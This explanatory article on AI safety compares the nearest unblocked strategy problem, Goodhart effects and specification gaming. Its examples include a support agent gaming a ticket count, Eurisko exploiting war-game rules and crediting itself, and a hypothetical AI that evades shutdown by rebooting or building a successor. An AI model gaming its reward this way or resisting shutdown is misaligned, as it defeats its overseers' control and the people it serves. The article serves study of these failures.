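# The nearest unblocked strategy problem, Goodhart effects and specification gaming: how they differ and how they are related

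## What are a nearest unblocked strategy, a Goodhart effect and specification gaming?

The nearest unblocked strategy problem, Goodhart effects and specification gaming are ideas from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. All three concern problems that arise when a system pursues a score that only stands in for what its designers want. The nearest unblocked strategy problem occurs when designers forbid a bad strategy and the system settles on a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a measure weakens or breaks the link between that measure and a goal. Specification gaming means doing literally what a task asks for while missing the point of the task.

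The term "Goodhart effect" comes from economics, "nearest unblocked strategy" from a website about AI alignment, and "specification gaming" from reinforcement learning. Writers on AI now often use these terms interchangeably, or use "reward hacking" to mean any of them.

### The vocabulary, with a robot that tidies the house

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, mentions a household robot whose designers want a clean house with everything where it belongs. They reward it for keeping visible clutter low, which is easier to compute. The robot could learn to earn a high reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

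The true objective, V, is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. In this example, it is a clean house. The proxy, U, is the score that stands in for V, and it goes up as the clutter in view goes down.

An optimizer is any process that selects options for a high score. For this robot, it is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries out behaviours and strengthens the ones that earn reward. An optimizer can also be a search program or an agent that compares plans before it acts. Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer selects. Training that compares ten thousand ways of clearing a floor applies more pressure than training that compares ten.

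The option set is the collection of strategies that the optimizer can find and carry out at a given time. It's easy to overlook because nobody writes it down and it changes. For example, a clumsy robot with the clutter reward may look well behaved because it can't open a cabinet to hide shoes inside. A better gripper would add that strategy to its option set, even if the reward stayed the same.

Now suppose the owners find their cutlery among the bed linen, and the designers subtract points for every item in the wrong cabinet. This penalty is a patch, which is a ban or penalty that designers add to a specification after they have seen or foreseen a bad behaviour. Further training moves the robot to another strategy, and this move is rerouting. The robot might start putting things where they belong, or it might push them under the table.

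*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also uses "patch" for an amendment that regulators make to close a loophole after people have found it. One of its examples concerns the trading plans that let company insiders in the United States schedule share sales in advance. Insiders could exploit the rules by setting up a plan shortly before an earnings announcement, and the patch forbids them from starting a new plan while they hold information that the market doesn't have.

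### Nearest unblocked strategy

The term comes from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), wrote many of them in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* introduces the term with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness, which its designers have somehow managed to express as a score over states of human brains.

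At first all goes well, and the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power. As the AI's understanding of the world improves, it finds a new option, administering heroin, which scores very well. The programmers notice the plan before the AI acts on it and add a penalty of 100 points for any event in which the AI gives heroin to a human.

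The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to administer cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, so the AI plans to research a new happiness drug that isn't on any list. With some work, the programmers find a category to penalize that is wide enough to cover the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on anybody. The AI then plans to build a separate machine that gives people heroin. When the programmers penalize the use of machines, it plans to pay humans to do it. The programmers then penalize all involuntary drugging for happiness, whoever does it, with an exception so that the AI won't try to shut down the beneficial parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI starts to plan an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use, and the programmers penalize persuasion as well.

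The AI then goes back to helping landladies with their garbage. Things look fine until it is so capable that nobody can edit it against its will. By then it can also alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

The score still counts happy brain states, and each patch removes one route to them but leaves similar routes open, so rerouting doesn't require a hidden fondness for drugs. The nearest unblocked strategy problem is the tendency of rerouting to end at a strategy that the patch does not cover, but that is much like the forbidden one and as bad. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later forum post, describes the replacement slightly more cautiously as "maybe just as dangerous". The caution seems right, since rerouting can also end somewhere harmless, as it does in the story after the ban on persuasion, at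 least for a while.

The story is a thought experiment with generous assumptions. The programmers always see the plan in time, and until the last step the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits. Arbital concedes that the story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users indefinitely, but advises against relying on that. The page also gives an example from human behavior. When lawmakers ban a profitable practice, the people profiting from it very often switch to one that barely evades the law, if they expect nobody to punish them for keeping to its letter. As the page admits, people who obey laws are a poor model of a mathematical algorithm, so the example makes the pattern plausible but doesn't show that any AI system has it.

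### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is some forty years older and began as a joke. In the early 1970s central banks started to steer by monetary targets. They couldn't control inflation directly, so each bank tried to manage a measure of the money supply instead. It chose the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals were partly responsible, but the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

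In an account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law.

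Most people now know the law in a different wording, which Goodhart credits to a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording shifts the subject slightly, because Goodhart was talking about a pattern in data that an authority tries to exploit. His explanation was mostly about incentives. People who know of a target adjust their behaviour to meet it. He added that the authorities also have an incentive to show that they are hitting their targets, and may ignore it when they see somebody manipulating the figures.

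Paying programmers per line of code is a standard illustration of a Goodhart effect. Before pay depends on it, the number of lines a programmer writes may indicate how much work they did. *software metric outliers* (2020), a blog post on measuring programmers, predicts that once line count becomes the measure of productivity, programmers will write more lines without being more productive. Productivity may even fall, because programmers who reuse existing code, which is usually good practice, write fewer new lines.

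The law has since spread so widely that it may no longer be clear what the term means, according to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, says that the law is not a single phenomenon and names four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. "Goodhart effect" is a useful general term for the outcome of any of these mechanisms, in which the link between a proxy and the true objective weakens or collapses under optimization. The effect can occur without a patch or an AI system.

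### Specification gaming

Researchers saw specification gaming before it had that name. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a genetic algorithm (a search that imitates natural selection) that was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time. Instead, it evolved a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, merged several lists of such examples into one, titled *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She called the category somewhat vague, and wanted it to include behaviours that are clearly hacks and exclude solutions that are merely poor.

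Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework is gaming the specification if the point of the homework was to learn the material.

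Their main example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the bottom face of the red block was while the arm wasn't touching it. Instead of learning the fairly difficult manoeuvre of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, the arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. To rule this out, the designers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, which nobody stacking blocks by hand would think to mention.

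Krakovna and colleagues blame the flipped block on the specification, not the learning algorithm. The result is good news for someone who is only testing whether an algorithm can find high-reward behaviour, but a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks. The researchers compare it with the 37th move of the second game that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That move was also an unforeseen way to get a high score, and it astonished experts and helped to win the game. The researchers see a spectrum between the two cases and know of no objective way to tell them apart, so calling a behaviour specification gaming always involves a judgement about what somebody intended.

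### "Reward hacking" and two neighbouring terms

Much of the confusion comes from the term "reward hacking". Amodei and colleagues use it for cases where an objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent. This is almost the same as the later definition of specification gaming. They list six sources of reward hacking, and Goodhart's law is one of them. In their example, the designer of another cleaning robot notices that cleaning an office well usually uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

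So in 2016 Goodhart's law was treated as one of several causes of reward hacking. Three years later, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar reversed this relationship in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, which treats specification gaming as a type of Goodhart effect. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward gaming" in its title but defines "reward hacking" in its abstract, as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition is close to that of a harmful Goodhart effect.

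Writers still use these terms in different ways. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law as descriptions of much the same dynamic. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* discusses two different things that share the label. The nearest unblocked strategy overlaps with these terms too, though it is mentioned less often by name, since every drug plan in the happiness story maximizes a patched score in a way that violates the score's intent.

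Perverse instantiation and edge instantiation are related terms. Perverse instantiation, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is when an AI does what people asked for in a way they never foresaw and would hate. The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. Edge instantiation, described in Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, is the tendency of the best-scoring option to be an extreme one. For example, a goal of making as many smiling faces as possible leads to molecule-sized smiley faces.

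Arbital classes edge instantiation as a special case of perverse instantiation and says it also follows the nearest unblocked strategy pattern. For example, an agent told to fill a cauldron may flood the workshop. If it is then forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays within the limit but builds other agents that flood the workshop.

A single plan can fit several of these terms. Giving people heroin is specification gaming because it satisfies the letter of "produce happiness" but not the intent. It is also a Goodhart effect because a high happiness score no longer goes with a good life. If the programmers penalize giving heroin and the AI switches to cocaine, the new plan is a nearest unblocked strategy. Are these three names for the same thing, and would picking the wrong one affect what the programmers should do next?

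## What happens when a bad strategy is blocked?

Arbital has a notation for the steps that the programmers in its happiness story repeat with each penalty they add. Uᵢ is the score that the AI optimizes in round *i*, and Xᵢ is the best option it can find under that score. The programmers see that Xᵢ is bad and devise a penalty, Pᵢ, to exclude it. Adding Pᵢ to Uᵢ gives a new score, Uᵢ₊₁, under which the AI chooses another option, Xᵢ*, that seems acceptable. Then the option set grows, because the AI has become smarter or has gained new tools. The score Uᵢ₊₁ hasn't changed, but it now has a new best option, Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ. The programmers then devise Pᵢ₊₁ to exclude Xᵢ₊₁.

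### A support desk that counts closed tickets

In an invented example, a company uses a software agent to handle support tickets and scores it on a proxy, U, the number of tickets it closes. The true objective, V, is to solve customers' problems. V is zero if the company would do just as well without the agent.

The agent starts with five options. Closing tickets unanswered scores 100 on U and −20 on V. Sending a stock reply before closing them takes slightly longer (97, −15), as does merging tickets and closing them all (94, −10). The agent can also tell customers to write to a mailbox that is full, which closes their tickets as "referred" and loses their messages (80, −60). Or it can solve the tickets, which is slow (60, 60). Whenever the agent takes a bad option, the designers ban that option.

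| Round | What has changed | What the agent does | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | closes tickets unanswered | 100 | −20 |
| 2 | ban on closing unanswered tickets | sends a stock reply and closes | 97 | −15 |
| 3 | ban on stock replies | merges tickets and closes | 94 | −10 |
| 4 | ban on merging | sends customers to a full mailbox | 80 | −60 |
| 5 | ban on the mailbox | solves tickets | 60 | 60 |
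| 6 | agent gets a telephone | presses customers to withdraw tickets | 90 | −30 |

After the first ban, the agent still ignores customers but sends them a stock reply. The stock reply is a nearest unblocked strategy, and so is merging. V rises from −20 to −10, and a manager who watched only these rounds might conclude that the bans were working. After merging is banned, the agent switches to the full mailbox, a different trick that does far more harm. It does honest work only after that is banned too.

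The winning strategy's U falls with every ban. In general, it can only fall or stay the same, because removing options from a fixed set can never raise the maximum. Its V can also rise. In this example V rises slightly, drops by 50 points and then rises by 120, because the agent's choice doesn't depend on V. Only the people writing the bans consider V, and they do so after the agent has chosen.

In round 5 the agent solves tickets only because the designers have banned everything else it could do for a higher score. The system looks fixed, and testing would reveal no problems. But once the company lets the agent phone customers, it can press them to withdraw their tickets (90, −30), which scores higher than the 60 it gets for solving them. The scoring is the same as before and all four bans are still in force, but none of them covers phone calls.

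Arbital's *Context disaster* describes this semi-formally. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of policies available during development and Π₂ the wider set available later. The problem arises when the policy in Π₁ with the highest U has a V above zero, and the policy in Π₂ with the highest U has a V below zero. For the support desk these values are 60 and −30. Good behaviour in round 5 is sound evidence about the options available then, but there's no statistical guarantee that it carries over to a larger set. Arbital distinguishes this from a case where the AI behaves well for now because it predicts that its programmers would otherwise correct it. The ticket agent makes no such prediction, and behaved well in round 5 only because it didn't have a telephone.

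Arbital's notation describes delayed rerouting, in which a patch seems to work until the agent gains new options. Rerouting can also happen at once, using options the agent already had, as in rounds 2 to 4. Immediate rerouting is much safer because the designers discover it the next time they check.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

Unlike a ban, a penalty leaves the option available but lowers its score. Suppose the designers had responded to round 1 by deducting 2 points for closing tickets unanswered. That option would then score 98, still more than the 97 for a stock reply, so the agent would keep closing tickets unanswered. With a penalty of 5, it would score 95, and the agent would switch to stock replies.

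The switch happens at a penalty of 3, where the two options tie. Raising the penalty further changes nothing. A penalty of 5,000 produces the same stock replies as a penalty of 5, since neither lowers the stock reply's score. The 100-point penalty for giving people heroin in the happiness story works the same way, and it's enough only as long as no heroin plan outscores the best alternative by more than 100.

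A small penalty can also undo the effect of an earlier one. If the designers deduct 5 points for closing tickets unanswered and later 5 for stock replies, those strategies score 95 and 92, while merging scores 94. The agent then goes back to closing tickets unanswered, which the designers thought they had dealt with.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this kind of jump can make a penalty useless as a substitute for a limit. In their example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the task to minimizing cos x + c sin x, where c sets the size of the penalty. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which respects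 the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives the right answer.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs with different penalties to train a network that used about half of its parameters. They recommend writing non-negotiable requirements into the problem as constraints. For the ticket agent, a constraint on closing unanswered tickets would remove the need to choose how many points to deduct, but it would not prevent stock replies any better than a penalty does.

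### What the loop needs

Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem: a search that can find substitutes, a rich domain, and the lack of an exact specification of what people value.

Many programs don't search for a substitute when a strategy is blocked. A script that closes every ticket after 30 days is as bad for customers as the agent in round 1, but if the company deletes the line that closes them, the tickets stay open. The agent, however, selects actions by what they lead to, so when one way of getting tickets closed is blocked, it chooses another.

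*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence if its strategies are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if people can't easily use its known mechanics to rule out a given event. Arbital contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, treated as a pure game of logic. If the designers of a tic-tac-toe program penalize playing in the centre, the program will still take its next-best move. But there are only eight other squares, so the designers can check that none of them works almost exactly like the centre while falling outside the definition of "centre".

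The support desk as tabulated is also a narrow domain. Anyone who had a list of the agent's five options would ban four of them at the start. Real support desks are harder because nobody has a complete list of options, and even the table left out the telephone trick. Even a board game is a rich domain when it is played in a physical room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that include bribing the opponent with candy, switching pieces while nobody is looking and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

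Chess also illustrates the remaining precondition. People can't reliably identify winning moves, but they can define a won position exactly for a program, so they don't have to keep patching its criteria for good play. Likewise, if the company could score its agent on V itself, solving tickets would score highest in round 1 without any bans, and the telephone would make no difference.

According to Arbital, the usual obstacle is that human words hide much complexity. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. "Close the tickets, but not in some worthless way" sounds simple to a person who already knows which ways are worthless. Conveying the same boundary to an agent through bans or labelled examples would take far more information than the sentence contains, so the bans or examples are likely to miss some worthless ways.

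An exact definition of success helps only if it guides the search. Arbital describes a hypothetical, very early chess program that, for some reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid this, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but this program chooses its moves by a cruder criterion.

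Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that people would probably never build a system that maximizes something minus an ad hoc penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He saw the problem as an argument against one way of building AI rather than a difficulty every design must overcome. The page's author replied that advanced agents probably would end up maximizing something over a rich space, and agreed to state on the page when the problem arises. The exchange didn't settle the matter, but it makes clear that the loop is predicted only for systems that meet the preconditions, not for every ban.

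### Next-best or nearest?

The name "nearest unblocked strategy" implies that the replacement will be close to the blocked strategy. *Patch resistant*, an article on difficulties that reappear elsewhere after a simple fix, also predicts that the next-best course of action is "liable to be highly similar" to the blocked one. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason. The AI was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored highly, and there are likely to be other high-scoring behaviours close to it.

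The last step of this argument assumes that similar strategies earn similar scores, which is often but not always true. Closing a ticket with a stock reply is almost the same as closing it without one, and it scores 3 points lower. But suppose an agent gets its reward by typing a stolen password, and the designers change the password. The most similar strategy would be to type the old password with one letter altered, which earns nothing. The next-best strategy might be very different, such as phoning somebody to ask for the new password.

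Even when scores change gradually from one strategy to the next, some close neighbour of the banned option will score nearly as much, but a distant option might score more than that neighbour. If sending customers to the full mailbox had scored 98 instead of 80, the first ban would have moved the agent there instead of to the stock reply. The optimizer takes the next-best option it can find, which is not always the nearest. In the ticket example, the next-best option is also the nearest after the first two bans, but not after the third.

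What happens next also depends on the kind of optimizer. A learning algorithm that changes its behaviour in small steps starts from the strategy it was using when the ban took effect. It may settle on a mediocre strategy similar to that one without ever trying a better but less similar one. A planner that compares all its options from scratch has no bias towards its previous strategy.

The word "similar" is also somewhat vague. The main example in *Patch resistant* is an AI that deletes its shutdown function because being switched off would interfere with its goal. The designers deduct a million points for deleting or disabling the function, so the AI writes another function that reboots it after the shutdown. They then deduct a million points for operating after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to pursue the goal while it is switched off. Deleting code, rebooting and building a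 new agent are quite different actions, but they all let work on the goal continue.

If "similar" means only that a strategy achieves the same result, the prediction is almost uninformative, because any strategy that scores well on a measure of results will be similar in that sense. The prediction is more useful if "similar" refers to the method, as with heroin and cocaine, because designers then know roughly where to look for the replacement. But that version can be false, and designers who checked only for methods like the last bad one would have missed the full mailbox.

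### Eurisko and the rules of a war game

A commenter on the forum post described a real AI from the early 1980s that reportedly found a nearby unblocked strategy several times after people patched it. The AI was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, and the patches were changes to the rules of a war game. Lenat's first-hand account in *EURISKO* (1983) supports part of this description.

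In the game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. A fleet could have up to 100 ships with about 50 design parameters each, so nobody could check all the possibilities. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, worked out what distinguished the winner from the loser, and used that to design the next fleet. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it went through about 10,000 battles.

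Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won easily with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with lots of small weapons. It also had one tiny boat so agile that no ordinary enemy ship could hit it.

Lenat describes Eurisko's discoveries as unrealistic loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

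The organisers then changed the rules to prohibit repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable boat almost worthless. Lenat's companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), describes two more tactics that the new rules restricted. Eurisko's fighters had carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier and then thrown it away. The new rules banned such fighters. Eurisko's damaged warships could also swap places instantly with fuel ships in the rear, and the new rules slowed this down. Eurisko designed another fleet for the 1982 tournament and won again.

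People blocked a set of winning strategies and the same search for victories found new ones, which fits the loop well. But the replacement was hardly the nearest one. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before. Still, neither fleet had many big guns, and experienced players jeered at both for it. One new trick also looks like a substitute for an old one. In 1981 damaged ships had slipped to the rear, and in 1982 a damaged ship could fire on itself and sink so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. But a rule-maker who had studied the 1981 winner and guarded against anything like it would not have anticipated the 1982 fleet.

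According to Lenat, the organisers' rule changes also introduced more loopholes than they eliminated, whereas a ban on stock replies, as in the ticket example, only removes an option. When rules are this intricate, a patch can add more options than it removes, even if the optimizer becomes no more capable.

Whether anything went wrong also depends on whose objective is considered. The organisers wanted a contest between the kinds of fleet they had in mind, so for them the rules were a flawed proxy. Lenat's true objective was to win the tournament, which Eurisko achieved, and he writes that loopholes were no bad thing given that aim.

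Eurisko's rules of thumb about where to search carried over best from one year to the next. In 1981 it had formed the rule that the right design is nearly always close to an extreme but not quite there, such as 96 ships when the limit is 100. In 1982 this rule quickly led it to a ship with massive firepower and practically no defence, which made its opponent in the final resign without firing a shot. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) had suggested that rules of thumb work because advice that is useful in one situation tends to be useful in similar ones. That would explain how a program can adapt quickly to a patch even when its new strategy looks nothing like the old one. The organisers released the final rules only about a week before the 1982 event, and Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year.

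Eurisko won once more after one round of rule changes, so "several times" is an overstatement. In his 1983 paper, Lenat looked ahead to a third tournament under new rules. By the time he spoke to Johnson, the organisers had told him they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again, and he had withdrawn it.

Eurisko also had help from Lenat, who went through its results about every 12 hours, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%, although he says the program came up with all the innovative designs. Most of the story is known only from Lenat's own account, but people may now be able to check some of it. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a later web page, reports that the program's code has turned up in public archives, possibly including the part for Traveller.

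Lenat's program Eurisko gave each of its rules a worth of up to 1,000 points, and one new rule quickly reached 999. Lenat found that the rule did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. He found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

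## How does rerouting differ from optimizing a proxy too hard?

In the support desk example, the designers changed the score after every bad result, and the agent always took the highest-scoring option it had. They could instead have kept the score fixed and varied how hard the agent searched for a high score. Searching harder often improves results at first and then makes them worse. Overoptimization means optimizing a fixed proxy, U, past the point where the true objective, V, starts to fall. It differs from rerouting because it needs no patch, although both can end with an agent that closes tickets without helping anyone.

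### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Suppose somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high, because an upward error makes an option more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

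The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. In their 2007 correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for several separations. At a separation of 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but it still exceeds that option's true value by an average of 0.54 (first printed as 0.22). At a separation of 3, the average excess is only 0.07. A decision-maker can therefore be disappointed without having chosen badly, since picking the highest estimate is still sensible when the estimates are equally noisy, as they are here. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, also treats the overestimate and the regret over a choice as separate problems, and shows that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker cares about.

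The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2. Five other actions are worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. The problem gets worse as the number of options grows, because a very large overestimate becomes more likely.

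Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky's term, extends this from estimates to proxies. An agent that powerfully optimizes U will tend to end up where U is higher than V, even if it isn't looking for such places, because very high values of U are unusually likely to occur where U diverges from V.

Better information corrects an error of estimation but not an error in the proxy. Even if the ticket agent knew exactly how many tickets every strategy would close, the count still wouldn't measure whether customers got any help. Arbital describes an AI whose designers have defined its goal by reference to human brains. While the AI is unsure what the definition implies, it listens when people object to its plans. Later it scans a brain, works out that the definition favours feeding people heroin, and no longer learns anything from hearing them shout "stop".

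### Noise and extremes

How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. In the simplest kind, the metric U equals the goal V plus noise, which produces what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high U selects partly for V and partly for noise, so V will predictably be lower than U suggests. This effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

It can still be worth optimizing harder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if V and the noise are independent and normal, each extra point of U brings a fixed fraction of a point of V. The fraction is the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and the noise. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 20 points above average is worth 10 more than average, and one that scores 40 above is worth 20 more. The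 second option has twice the gap between score and value, but it is still the better choice. A commenter quoted in the essay *Constructing Goodhart* says "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy" when the noise is of this sort.

Arbital mentions the same exception, which Scott Garrabrant pointed out, and concedes that nobody had yet written out convincingly when Goodhart's curse applies.

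Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. U and V are correlated over the ordinary range, where people chose the proxy, but not at the extreme values that optimization reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The designers may have used too simple a model, such as a straight line for a relationship that curves outside the range of their data. Or the relationship itself may change at extreme values, as the one between height and wind speed does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) may keep favouring longer answers well after extra length has stopped helping.

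V often falls because of a trade-off between what the proxy counts and what it leaves out. *Constructing Goodhart* retells the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A badly run factory may at first be able to make more nails without making them any worse. Once it has used up the easy improvements, it can raise the number only by making the nails smaller or weaker.

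Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a numerical example. V is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be no more than 20. The proxy measures only x. Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3, where V is 6. At first, x can rise to about 3.58 without reducing y, which raises V to 6.58. After that, every gain in x requires a larger loss in y. When x reaches its maximum of about 4.25, y is zero and V has dropped to 4.25. If the world had started at x = y = 2, where V is 4, it would have ended at the same point, slightly better off than before. Optimizing a proxy to the limit can therefore lose most of the value gained along the way and still be better than doing nothing.

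### Light and heavy tails

Even plain noise can make hard optimization pointless if large errors are common enough. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The normal distribution has a light tail, so an error at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. If it falls as 1/*x*², for instance, an error that exceeds 4 has a 64% chance of exceeding 5.

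*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, explains why this makes a difference. A very high score must come from a high V, a large error or some of each. If both are normally distributed, the most likely combination is some of each, so expected V keeps rising with the score. But if the error has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary V. As the score increases, expected V then rises at first but eventually falls back to the average for unselected options. The post calls this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, because as long as error and V are independent, the result is no worse on average than choosing at random.

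Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove related results for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well with a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original language model. If errors make the rewards heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while hardly straying from the original, by occasionally giving an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. These policies are no more useful than the original model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the best of several answers avoids the severe form of this problem for a class of moderately heavy-tailed rewards.

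In that simpler method, best-of-n sampling, a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes *n* a convenient measure of optimization pressure. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens to V as *n* grows, assuming that V is bounded.

| Errors in the score | Expected V as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, equally spread for all answers | Keeps rising towards the best possible value |
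| Laplace, with a tail that falls exponentially | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average of a random answer |
| Normal, most widely spread for bad answers | Can end below a random answer |

The errors in the last row have light tails but still do harm, because the bad options have the most variable scores and so the highest scores come from them. The same thing happens in Arbital's example with ten actions.

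Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same pattern where every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Picking the top-scoring answer helps when there are few samples, because the difference in averages matters most. As the number of samples grows, the difference in spread matters more, and the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be wrong. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up when the number of samples is roughly *n* = exp(D²/2S²), where D is the difference between the averages and S the difference between the standard deviations. If D is 1 and S is 0.5, that is about 7 samples. If S is 0.25, it is about 3,000. A modest change in the reward model could therefore move this point from a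 handful of samples to far more than its developers tested.

When V and the error depend on each other, heavy tails alone don't determine the outcome either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal may not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%. The harm can be unlimited if the errors have their thickest tail among the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, where the correlation between U and V disappears among the top options while V continues to rise. This happens when V and the error are normally distributed, even if correlated, provided V varies more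 than the error. They also construct an example with heavy-tailed errors in which V falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter.

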